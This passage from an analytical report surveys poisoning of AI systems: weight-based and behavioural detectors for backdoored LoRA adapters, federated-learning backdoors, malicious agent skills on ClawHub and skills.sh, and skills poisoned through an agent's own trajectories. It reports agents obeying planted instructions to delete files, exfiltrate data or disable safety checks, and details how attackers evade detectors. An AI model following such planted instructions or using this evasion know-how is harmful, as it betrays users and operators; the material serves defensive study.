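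Liu and colleagues also deleted parts of the poisoned maths adapter to find where the backdoor was. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's representation separately. When they deleted the feed-forward part of the adapter, the rate of company-name insertions fell from 92.5 to 35 per cent and the maths score did not drop. Deleting any one of the attention matrices weakened this backdoor much less. A detector that examines only attention could therefore miss much of a backdoor.

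### Twenty numbers for each adapter

The simplest of the recent detectors examines only the attention weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a backdoor is a simple rule, a trigger followed by a response, and that a simple rule should dominate the update. Their detector works without the trigger or the training data, and it never runs the model.

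It begins with the singular values of the update *BA*. Any matrix is a sum of separate input-output pairings, like the pattern *a* and the push *b* above, and each singular value measures the strength of one pairing. An update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and the software can compute them from a 16-by-16 matrix instead of the full one.

It then calculates five statistics:

- the largest singular value, *σ*₁;
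- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the update and equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values;
- the concentration, *E* = *σ*₁ / Σ*σⱼ*, which is the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy, *H* = −Σ*πⱼ* ln *πⱼ*, where *πⱼ* is each singular value's share of the total, so that *H* is high when the shares are even;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the update are far larger than the rest.

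An update with just two singular values, 9 and 1, has a concentration of 9/10, or 0.9, and an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. With singular values of 5 and 5, the concentration is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible for two values. Multiplying an update by ten makes its norm ten times larger but leaves concentration and entropy unchanged, because they depend only on each singular value's share of the total. Concentration and entropy therefore describe an update's shape, while the norm describes its size, and the 2026 studies differ on this distinction.

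Attention uses four matrices (query, key, value and output), and five statistics for each give 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers put these numbers on a common scale and fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags any adapter whose score reaches a threshold.

They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they calibrated a separate detector on 400 harmless adapters, trained for eight tasks such as coding and question answering, and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters were triggered by a rare piece of text and half by a short everyday phrase, and 1, 3 or 5 per cent of their training data was poisoned. They then tested each detector on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and it classified all 100 correctly.

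### How much a perfect score is worth

A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters could still have a true false-positive rate of 6 per cent, because a detector with that rate would get the same result about one time in 20. The same limit applies to the share of poisoned adapters it misses. Pooling the three models gives 150 harmless adapters and lowers the limit to about 2 per cent, although this treats three separate detectors as one.

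The difference matters at the scale of a public repository, the use Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters are poisoned. A detector that caught all 100 but had a 6 per cent false-positive rate would also flag about 6,000 harmless adapters, so only one flag in 61 would be correct. For a help desk that receives one adapter a week, calibration is the more serious obstacle. The signature of poisoning differed between model families, so the company would need a new set of labelled adapters for a new base model. The researchers used 500, which the help desk would take almost ten years to receive.

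The test also closely resembled the calibration, with the same two kinds of trigger, the same poisoning rates and simple fixed responses. A side experiment on the Llama model suggests that weaker poisoning can be harder to see in the weights. The researchers converted the strongest direction of each poisoned update into words and looked for the attacker's chosen output among the top 20. At 5 per cent poisoning, it ranked about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, it was usually absent, as it was in harmless adapters. The full detector still caught these weaker attacks, but a subtle behaviour with no fixed wording might leave less evidence in the weights.

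The adapters also changed only one layer of each model, the 21st, whereas people usually apply LoRA to many. In a separate comparison of layers, poisoned and harmless adapters were much harder to tell apart in the early layers than in the late ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could try to train a less conspicuous update, perhaps weakening the backdoor, but they do not examine that case.

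### When the attack is unfamiliar

An earlier study, *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), tested more kinds of attack. Its collection of 13,300 harmless and poisoned adapters covers several base models, five variants of LoRA, and triggers ranging from rare words to a biblical writing style. Its detector feeds the reconstructed updates from every layer into a neural network instead of reducing each adapter to a few statistics. For Llama-2-7B, this means more than a billion numbers per adapter.

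PEFTGuard's accuracy on familiar attacks was between 98 and 100 per cent in most tests. On adapters that follow general instructions, the only earlier method that could be compared with it scored 51 per cent. PEFTGuard also needs less calibration than its size suggests, since training on 100 adapters gave 97 per cent accuracy in one experiment. But, like the 20-number detector, it needs a new classifier for a base model whose matrices have different dimensions.

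Sun and colleagues tested detectors on attacks missing from their training data, and the results are the best available evidence that a perfect score on familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. A detector trained only on rare-word triggers scored exactly 50 per cent on triggers based on fixed sentences, altered grammar and altered style, the same as guessing. Some detectors transferred better, and one trained on altered grammar scored 95 per cent on altered style. When the researchers trained on three of the four attacks and averaged several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth rose to between 90 and 95 per cent. Variety in the calibration set evidently helps a great deal, but all four attacks were already in the literature, and a new one might differ more from the training examples.

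When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, every harmless adapter scored higher than every poisoned one. The detector's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.000. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier had found a real difference between the two groups, but that difference ran in the opposite direction in AdaLoRA adapters.

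Sun and colleagues tested attackers who try to evade detection. Adding random noise to the weights never worked. Attackers who could train a copy of the detector on the same data did better, but usually with some loss of performance. In the most extreme cases, every altered adapter passed the detector, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. They consider this a considerable drawback for the attacker, yet some of the intermediate results favour the attacker. In one setting, about 87 per cent of the altered adapters passed, the backdoor still worked 57 per cent of the time on average, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 97 per cent. That success rate would be enough for an attacker who can file unlimited help-desk tickets and try again when the backdoor fails.

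### What the model takes the trigger to be

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the weights of poisoned adapters. The adapters were trained only to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. The poisoned training examples were injections labelled harmless, each preceded by a citation of an RFC, a technical internet standard. An attacker who knew that the citation was the trigger could then get injections past the filter.

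Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, while adding ten gave 2 per cent. Between 10 and 25 examples, the result depended heavily on the random seed and on which examples the attack used. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B was easier to poison, with an average success rate of 85 per cent from ten examples. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed in either model. A lower adapter rank gave some protection. At rank 8, 25 examples gave only 53 per cent success on the small model, again with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Operators can choose the rank only if they train the adapter themselves rather than buy it finished.

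The small Qwen model learned a broader trigger than the one Lelle had chosen. After 50 poisoned examples, all with the same RFC citation, other RFC citations triggered the hidden behaviour 96 per cent of the time. Citations of other technical standards in the same format triggered it only 17 per cent of the time. The model was apparently responding to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation.

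Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded to the opening word of the trigger instead. On the two adapters where the attack worked well, prefixes beginning with the letters "per" succeeded 84 to 90 per cent of the time, and other prefixes 6 to 10 per cent. Even a nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory" worked. On the small Qwen model, Lelle also tested a longer trigger made of everyday words, a false claim of administrator authority. Of the other phrases Lelle tried there, only close variants of the trigger worked.

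A backdoor can generalise to inputs that don't contain its exact trigger phrase, so a defender who knows the phrase may still underestimate the range of inputs that activate the backdoor. This generalisation also helps defenders who don't know the phrase, because their tests can activate the backdoor without it.

### Probing with prefixes

Lelle's behavioural detector uses this. It puts each of 21 prefixes in front of known injections and records how often the adapter classifies the result as harmless. It then computes the mean of these rates and the outlier gap, which is the highest rate minus the mean. If one prefix always works and the other 20 never do, the mean is about 0.05 and the gap 0.95. If ten always work and the rest never do, the mean rises to 0.48 and the gap falls to 0.52. The gap is good at revealing a narrow backdoor, and the mean helps detect a broad one.

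Lelle calibrated the detector on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones. It caught all 30 with no false alarms, even when the prefixes didn't include the exact trigger, as long as they included another RFC citation. Without any RFC citations, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic. The ones it missed had backdoors that worked only some of the time. With the same thresholds, it also correctly classified small groups of adapters for Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. Lelle concludes that the behavioural detector is the one defenders can reuse on different models.

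That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Finding no false alarms on four clean adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of 53 per cent. His own results for the administrator trigger include a clean adapter with an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. In the same experiment, when he removed all the prefixes resembling the trigger, the gap no longer separated clean from poisoned adapters. The mean flagged two of three and left the third on the borderline.

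The method also requires knowing what a wrong answer looks like. This is easy for a filter with two possible labels. But the help desk's assistant writes free text and takes actions, so the company would have to guess both what might trigger a backdoor and what the backdoor might do. Searching whole models for unknown triggers has its own limits, some of them mathematical.

### Do the 2026 studies agree about the weights?

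Lelle's weight-only detector measures the size of the update in each of 196 matrices, adjusts each size for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation across the matrices. On the small Qwen model, every poisoned adapter had a larger spread than every clean one. The computation takes less than a second and doesn't require running the model.

The method failed on Qwen 7B, where the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.65. The best of the 19 statistics tested caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. The random starting point of training now affected the statistic more than the poison did. Part of the decline came from a harder test, because three of the poisoned adapters had only three poisoned examples each and barely worked as backdoors. But adapters with 15 poisoned examples, whose attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time, had the same average spread as clean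 ones. Even on the small model, the threshold calibrated at rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8 and all of them at rank 32.

The table compares his results with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, using the AUC of each statistic alone. Their figures are averages over the four attention matrices, and each range covers their three models.

| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle, Qwen 1.5B | Lelle, Qwen 7B | Lelle, Llama 1B |
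|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update (norm) | 0.57–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Spread of sizes across matrices | not reported | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Kurtosis | 0.79–0.98 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The two studies disagree about the main signal. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues find that shape distinguishes poisoned adapters and that size is nearly useless. Lelle finds that size is the best guide on the two smaller models, and he says his data decisively reject the idea that a backdoor concentrates in a few directions. Yet both studies find lower entropy in poisoned adapters, which is a sign of concentration, so "decisively" seems wrong. Entropy is the best single statistic only on Gemma, but it is the signal on which the studies come closest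 to agreeing.

The studies' designs probably account for much of the disagreement. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used harmless adapters from eight different tasks. Some tasks presumably require larger updates than others, which could hide a small increase due to poison. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from nearly the same data, so even an increase of 2 or 3 per cent stood out. A company comparing adapters from many suppliers is closer to the first study's situation, so it would probably find size less informative than Lelle did.

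They also examined different parts of the model. Lelle's adapters changed the feed-forward matrices as well as attention, and the feed-forward ones grew more under poisoning. He confirmed their importance by replacing some of a poisoned model's internal signals with those of a clean model. When he replaced the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21, attack success dropped from 73 to 3 per cent. Replacing the attention value signals never brought it below 47 per cent. This fits the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, and it means that the 20-number detector may succeed on adapters without a feed-forward part but miss useful evidence in adapters that have one. However, the matrix that grew most did not have the largest effect on the attack, so the biggest change in the weights is an unreliable guide to where the backdoor operates.

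The perfect score on Llama 1B is the weakest evidence because it compares only three clean adapters with three poisoned ones. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would perfectly separate two groups of three, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. About two of the 19 statistics should therefore do so by chance. Four did, but three of those are closely related measures of size.

### Updates pooled from many devices

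Some weight updates have no single author. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which averages them. With *n* participants, the server computes

*G*ₙₑ𝓌 = *G* + (1/*n*) · ΣΔ*ᵢ*

where *G* is the shared model and Δ*ᵢ* is the change from participant *i*. The server never receives the data, so it can't inspect the training examples.

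In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues described the classic attack, which they called model replacement. A single malicious participant could carry it out in a single round. The server averages the participants' changes, which divides each change by the number of participants. If the server accepts changes of any size, an attacker can enlarge his own enough to cancel the division. Late in training the honest changes are small and largely offset one another, so the server ends up with roughly the model the attacker wanted. A server can limit the size of each change, but privacy methods that conceal individual contributions make closer inspection difficult.

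In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues replied, in *Back to the Drawing Board*, that much of the research had given attackers unrealistic power. A production system may draw on millions of phones and use only a small sample in each round. An attacker would control a tiny share of those phones, and under those conditions simple defences that need little computation kept the shared model accurate. However, they concentrated on attacks that try to lower overall accuracy, so their result, like the classical bound on corrupted data, provides little evidence about backdoors.

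Lelle cites a 2026 study by Zhao, Hu and Liu in which the participants are honest but some of their training examples are poisoned. The attack succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time with less than 10 per cent of the data poisoned, and defences designed to find malicious participants did not stop it. This doesn't refute Shejwalkar and colleagues, because poisoning several per cent of the data on millions of phones would be very hard. But their reassurance depends on scale, and many organisations that pool updates are small. If ten companies jointly train a help-desk adapter, one compromised company is a tenth of the participants.

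## How have attackers used the skills that AI agents install?

Attackers have used skills mainly to steal passwords and other credentials. In early 2026, they uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to one public marketplace. That July, an attacker corrupted a family of skills on another marketplace after people had begun to install them. Nearly all the evidence comes from security companies, which have counted skills and installations but not victims.

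A skill takes effect without training, so an attacker doesn't need a minimum number of poisoned examples. The attacker only has to get one folder installed and get the agent or its owner to follow the instructions inside.

### How an agent uses a skill

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. Several dozen products now use it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with one required file. That file begins with a header that gives the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain other documents, data and scripts.

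An agent loads a skill in stages to save space in its context. At startup, its software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before any request. When a request arrives, the model uses the descriptions to pick the relevant skills and opens their main files. If an employee writes to the help desk about a forgotten password, the assistant opens the password skill but not the laptop skill. The assistant then opens other documents or runs scripts as the skill's instructions require. Normally only a script's output enters the context, so the model may act on a result without having read the code that produced it.

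Whoever creates a skill therefore writes both the description that leads the model to choose it and the instructions the model then follows. Those instructions have the same authority as the rest of the system prompt, and the agent carries them out with its existing permissions. For example, if the agent can reset accounts, a stranger who writes a skill can instruct it to reset one.

Li and colleagues express the exposure as a difference between two sets. Let *P* be everything the agent is able to do and *D* everything the skill declares that it will do. The user thinks he is approving *D*, but the skill can use all of *P*, so the unapproved part is

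*P* \ *D*

For the password skill, *D* might consist of looking up an employee and sending a reset link. If the assistant can also read every ticket and edit its own memory file, those actions are in *P* \ *D*, and the standard does not prevent the skill from using them.

### Three weaknesses in the design

Li and colleagues trace the most severe threats to three properties of the skill format, one of which is that it has no boundary between instructions and data. Databases solved a similar problem by receiving commands and values through separate channels, so a value is never run as a command. But a language model processes a skill's instructions and any web page the skill leads it to as the same kind of text.

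A single approval also lasts indefinitely, covering every later session and every action, however drastic. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated this danger with a skill that was presented as an image converter but also ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. Someone who approves an image converter has no reason to think he has approved ransomware. The approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so it still applies after the skill changes.

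The remaining weakness is that a skill's author can list the tools it may use, but the standard doesn't require the agent's software to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code applies the list when authorising tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. A reviewer who tests a skill in Claude Code and deploys it with the Agent SDK could lose a restriction without noticing.

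Marketplaces make these weaknesses easier to exploit. Li and colleagues write that the major ones require no security review before publication, whereas OpenAI reviewed every plugin in its former ChatGPT plugin store. Operators can limit the damage by using software that runs skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives a malicious skill much less access to files and the network than an ordinary laptop would.

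### How often agents follow a malicious skill

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in places where only data belongs, so they are little help with skills, which are made of instructions. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often agents carry out malicious instructions inside otherwise legitimate skills. It used 23 skills for work such as document processing, payments and healthcare, and paired malicious additions with ordinary user tasks to make 202 test cases. The agents ran in their makers' own software (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI).

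The researchers call thirty of the additions obvious. These include deleting all files and encrypting them for ransom, and no agent should ever carry any of them out. The table gives the attack success rates, first for a single attempt and then for an attacker who places the same instruction at five different points in the file and needs only one to work.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five positions |
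|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Small differences between the columns mean little because they cover different sets of attacks, 82 in one and 36 in the other. Differences between models are much larger, and they don't follow capability. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, carried out 7 of the 82 attacks, while Sonnet carried out 38. Haiku's rate may be low partly because it was unable to complete some attacks it hadn't recognised.

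The other 41 additions were contextual, meaning that the organisation's circumstances would determine whether they were legitimate or theft. For example, an instruction to copy every edited document to an outside server might be a backup routine or a leak. Without further guidance, agents carried out the contextual instructions between 41 and 79 per cent of the time. The upper figure is close to the "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract, but it is a poor measure of insecurity because Schmotz and colleagues regard these cases as ambiguous.

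A fairer test is whether agents respond to a security policy that explicitly forbids or authorises the action. Averaged over three models, agents followed contextual instructions 46.8 per cent of the time with no policy, 26.1 per cent when the policy forbade the action, and 43.1 per cent when it authorised the action. Perfect compliance would have produced rates of 0 and 100 per cent in the last two cases, but the difference was only 17 points. A rule in the system prompt evidently helps, but a company couldn't rely on it to protect its accounts.

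When attackers also controlled a sentence in the skill's description, their success rate rose by about 17 points, even with a warning in place. This may be because the model reads the description at startup, before the rest of the skill. A reviewer who skims the description therefore misses an important part of the skill. Contextual attacks succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time when the harmful action was hidden in a script, compared with 53.8 per cent when it was in written instructions. Scripts often worked because the agent ran them without reading them first.

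These rates could be too low for a determined attacker, since the researchers used fairly simple attacks and did not tailor them to each model. They could also be too high for current systems, because every model in the study dates from before March 2026. Beurer-Kellner works at Snyk, a security company that has audited skills with its own scanners, but his co-authors work at academic institutes in Tübingen. The test materials are also public, so anyone can repeat the work on newer models.

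### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, where it can execute commands and change files. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early February 2026, Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reported an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi judged 341 to be malicious and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign.

The skills looked like tools people might want. Koi's list includes 111 for cryptocurrency wallets and trading, 57 for YouTube, and 28 presented as tools for keeping software up to date. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's software, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills' documentation usually listed a required helper program, which was malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

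Other companies also counted malicious skills. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, covers more than 3,016 skills and reports malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. Those hundreds include skills that were only carelessly written, but VirusTotal classified all 314 skills it had analysed from one publisher as malicious. Li and colleagues cite a higher count from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives only a percentage.

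| Company | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | more than 3,016 | hundreds, some merely insecure | not given |
| Antiy | 5 February | not given | at least 1,184 | not given |
| Bitdefender | first week of February | not given | not given | about 17% |
| Koi | 16 February | more than 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |

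The totals are hard to reconcile. Antiy's is larger than the one Koi published 11 days later, when the marketplace had almost quadrupled in size. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed, or used a broader definition of a malicious skill. Between Koi's two audits, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, while their share of the marketplace fell by about a third. A reasonable estimate is that roughly one skill in ten was malicious in early February.

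All these companies sell security products, and Koi's report ends with an advertisement for its own. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, repeats Koi's figure, but Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's product, so this isn't independent support. The malware itself is better confirmed. Koi and VirusTotal published the same two file fingerprints, one each for the Windows and Mac programs, and Unit 42 notes that another company, Trend Micro, separately found skills distributing Atomic Stealer. The campaign certainly happened, but its scale is known only roughly. The number of people who lost anything is unknown because the published figures count skills.

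It is also unclear how much the agents mattered. In the examples Koi and VirusTotal describe, the documentation contains instructions for the human user to download a program or paste a command. VirusTotal calls the skill a "social engineering wrapper", meaning that it worked by deceiving a person. Much of the campaign was therefore ordinary malware distributed through a new marketplace, rather than poisoning in the sense of changing how an AI system behaves. In cases that Unit 42 studied later, similar instructions were written for the agent to carry out itself.

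ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every published skill, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that month. This makes ClawHub an exception, at least for automated checks, to Li and colleagues' claim that the major marketplaces have no mandatory review. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them.

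### A demonstration with a harmless payload

In June 2026, a security firm called AIR published a test it had run. AIR wrote a skill with no malicious content and submitted it to a community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The firm then advertised the skill on Instagram to designers, marketers and other people without technical training. The skill referred agents to documentation on a website that AIR controlled, and AIR later changed the site's content.

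The new content was harmless and collected only the user's email address. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Li and colleagues describe the same claim more strongly, writing that AIR "obtained control" of these agents. AIR sells protection, so reporting a large number of agents is good publicity for the firm.

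The method matters more than the number because it doesn't depend on AIR's count. The scanners were right, by their own standards, to pass the skill, because it contained nothing malicious. Li and colleagues cite the same firm's survey of 142,836 published skills, which found that 17,822, or about one in eight, take instructions from an outside source the firm considered untrusted. Most of the people who wrote these skills presumably mean no harm and are linking to useful documentation. But anyone who controls or breaks into one of those sources could change what the agents do without touching the skill.

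### The skills.sh campaign

The following month, a real attacker used a similar delay but changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, the registry run by Vercel. On 2 July 2026, someone created a near-copy of the online repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a very similar name. The copy included Paperclip's legitimate skills. By 5 July these skills, still harmless, had appeared on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installations.

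On 11 July the attacker changed the skills' setup instructions. An agent that followed the new version would download and run a program that searched the computer for passwords, cloud-computing credentials and the keys developers use to publish software. That day the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, and six of them had 46,600 installations in total. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting service GitHub, removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

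By then the family had been installed more than 1.7 million times, but Zenity Labs acknowledges that it doesn't know the number of unique victims. The total adds up the counters of many related skills, several of which refer to one another, so a person who installed six of them, or one on six machines, would count six times. Some installations also date from when the skills were still harmless. Installing a skill did not by itself run the malware, because the agent opened the altered document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs therefore distinguishes machines that ran the malicious program from those only exposed to it.

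Researchers outside the company, including Amazon's security service, have partly confirmed its findings. They reported as malicious two related packages that the same attacker had published on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. They found one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the corrupted skills remained on skills.sh for 22 days. Because the attacker used much the same malware on both registries, this roughly suggests that people watch skills.sh, the newer one, less closely. Only the registry's own counters support the 1.7 million figure. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats the figure from Zenity Labs but, despite its headline, notes that these were not unique users.

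### Why one review is not enough

The skills.sh campaign was a supply chain rug pull, MITRE's term for a component that is safe at first and turns malicious once people have adopted it. While the skill is harmless, it gains installations and a place on the trending list, which later users take as signs of quality. TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that attackers had apparently reserved for future use.

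A review at installation can't catch a rug pull, however careful the reviewer is, because the harmful text is added later. Suppose the help desk reads its password skill on 5 July, finds it sound and approves it. On 11 July the publisher adds a harmful line. The agent now reads the new version, but the approval given to the old one remains in force.

The company could instead approve one exact version and require a fresh review whenever the text changes. Li and colleagues recommend tying approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so that any alteration cancels it. This would have exposed the change to the Paperclip skills but not AIR's, because AIR changed only the website and left the skill's own files the same. Scripts that rely on outside software have the same problem. In January 2026 the security company SafeDep showed that a script can fetch the newest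 version of a software library each time it runs, including a malicious version published long after the review. The operator can prevent this by fixing the library's version in advance.

A company with three skills could manage to review and approve every change, but one with a hundred would soon approve updates without reading them, and would also delay updates that fix security flaws. Li and colleagues suggest asking for new approval only when a change is large enough to affect behaviour. That is sensible for routine edits but risky as a general rule, because an edit as small as deleting the word "not" from an identity check can reverse what the check does.

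### What attackers have not been caught doing

Li and colleagues analyse seven incidents involving skills. Real attackers carried out only two of them, the ClawHub and skills.sh campaigns. Four were demonstrations by researchers, and the other was a pair of flaws that researchers found in Claude Code. Both campaigns aimed mainly to steal credentials. To do that, the attacker needs the agent or its owner to run a program once. Neither campaign required a lasting change in how the agent reasons or answers questions.

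Unit 42 found two such skills on ClawHub. One offered advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges, mainly to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It made the agent recommend products from a list on the publisher's server and always include links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list, and therefore the agent's recommendations, at any time after the skill was installed. The other skill led agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, as part of a scheme in which he bought a new token cheaply before its public sale. Unit 42 does not report how many people acted on the advice or lost money.

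The scarcity of such cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Investigators can trace credential theft by looking for the attacker's server, recognising a known malware family or matching file fingerprints, but biased advice may leave no such trace. Schmotz and colleagues take the possibility seriously, since 19 of the 76 attacks they sorted by category aimed to bias or manipulate the agent's output, compared with 26 that aimed to steal data. At the help desk, a sentence in the password skill might let anyone claiming to be a senior manager skip the identity check. The sentence would contain no code and involve no outside server, so a reviewer would have to know the company's policy to see that it was wrong.

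## How can an agent's own experience produce a poisoned pack?

An agent that learns from its own work can write a poisoned skill itself if an attacker supplies some of that work. In one series of 600 trials, three misleading records in a batch of 30 produced a poisoned skill 91 per cent of the time. The attacker didn't have to publish a skill or break into the system that writes them. The evidence on skills comes from laboratories, and that study checked only the text of the finished skills, without having an agent act on them.

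In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds, on Twitter. Its website claimed that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (BBC, *Tay*). The company apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). The mechanism is uncertain, although people often cite Tay as a case of poisoning by users. Microsoft attributed the episode to a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, did not explain what it was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour Tay had learned and how much was only a reply to what people had just typed.

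### From trajectories to skills

Newer systems leave the model's weights unchanged and use an evolver to turn the trajectories of past tasks into skills that agents load for later ones. One attraction is that agents can share what they learn. Wang, Yu and colleagues argue in *SkillX* that agents learning in isolation waste effort rediscovering the same things, and their system builds a ready-made library of skills instead. A bad skill in a shared library would spread to other agents as easily as a good one.

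Researchers have attacked several such systems, including SkillClaw and Trace2Skill. SkillClaw pools the sessions of many users. Its evolver compares the sessions that involved a skill with the skill's current text, then revises the skill, creates a new one or does nothing. The system sends any change to every user. Trace2Skill has an agent work through a set of tasks. Separate language models then extract a reusable method from each success and a missing piece of guidance from each failure, and the system merges these lessons in several stages.

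Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, describe one round of such learning as

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ⊕ *E*(*F*(*T*ₜ), *S*ₜ)

Here *T* is the pool of trajectories, *F* is a filter, *E* is the evolver, *S* is the collection of skills, and ⊕ means applying the update. The attacker controls only a few of the trajectories in *T*. The filter and the evolver work as designed.

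Poisoning a skill this way requires three things, which Chen and colleagues call inclusion, attribution and realisation. Suppose an employee wants the help desk's password skill to exempt urgent requests from the identity check. For inclusion, his tickets must get past the filter and reach the evolver. For attribution, the evolver must then identify skipping the check as something that helped solve those tickets, rather than as a lapse by whoever handled them. For realisation, the exemption must survive summarising and merging and appear in the written skill.

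Chen and colleagues consider attribution the distinctive obstacle. It is also hard to strengthen without making the system worse at learning. An evolver is supposed to ignore accidents and keep whatever recurs and seems to help, so an attacker who can make a behaviour recur has done most of what is needed to make it look like a good lesson.

### Three records in thirty

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to corrupt a spreadsheet skill. Each batch had 27 clean records and three from the attacker, who could read the existing skill but not the other records or the evolver's instructions. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for four kinds of damage, such as a dummy web address in place of a server for stolen data. A trial counted as a success if the evolver added the target behaviour to the skill's text.

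SkillClaw wrote the behaviour into the skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the evolver, as GPT-5.4 wrote it in 70 of its 100 trials, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the larger of two Qwen3.5 models did so every time. Trace2Skill wrote the behaviour into the skill in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5 per cent.

| Behaviour added to the skill | SkillClaw (of 150) | Trace2Skill (of 150) |
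|---|---|---|
| Sending confidential data out | 137 | 101 |
| Deleting source files | 139 | 124 |
| Fetching software from a different source | 124 | 116 |
| Disabling safety checks | 146 | 28 |

Disabling safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. The attacker's records for Trace2Skill were failures, and its analysts looked for whatever would have prevented them. A missing software source is a plausible reason for a spreadsheet task to fail, but a safety check that was left on usually isn't. SkillClaw's evolver read records of successes, where skipping a check could look like ordinary workflow advice. So a company can't assume that a behaviour one evolver rejects will also fail with another.

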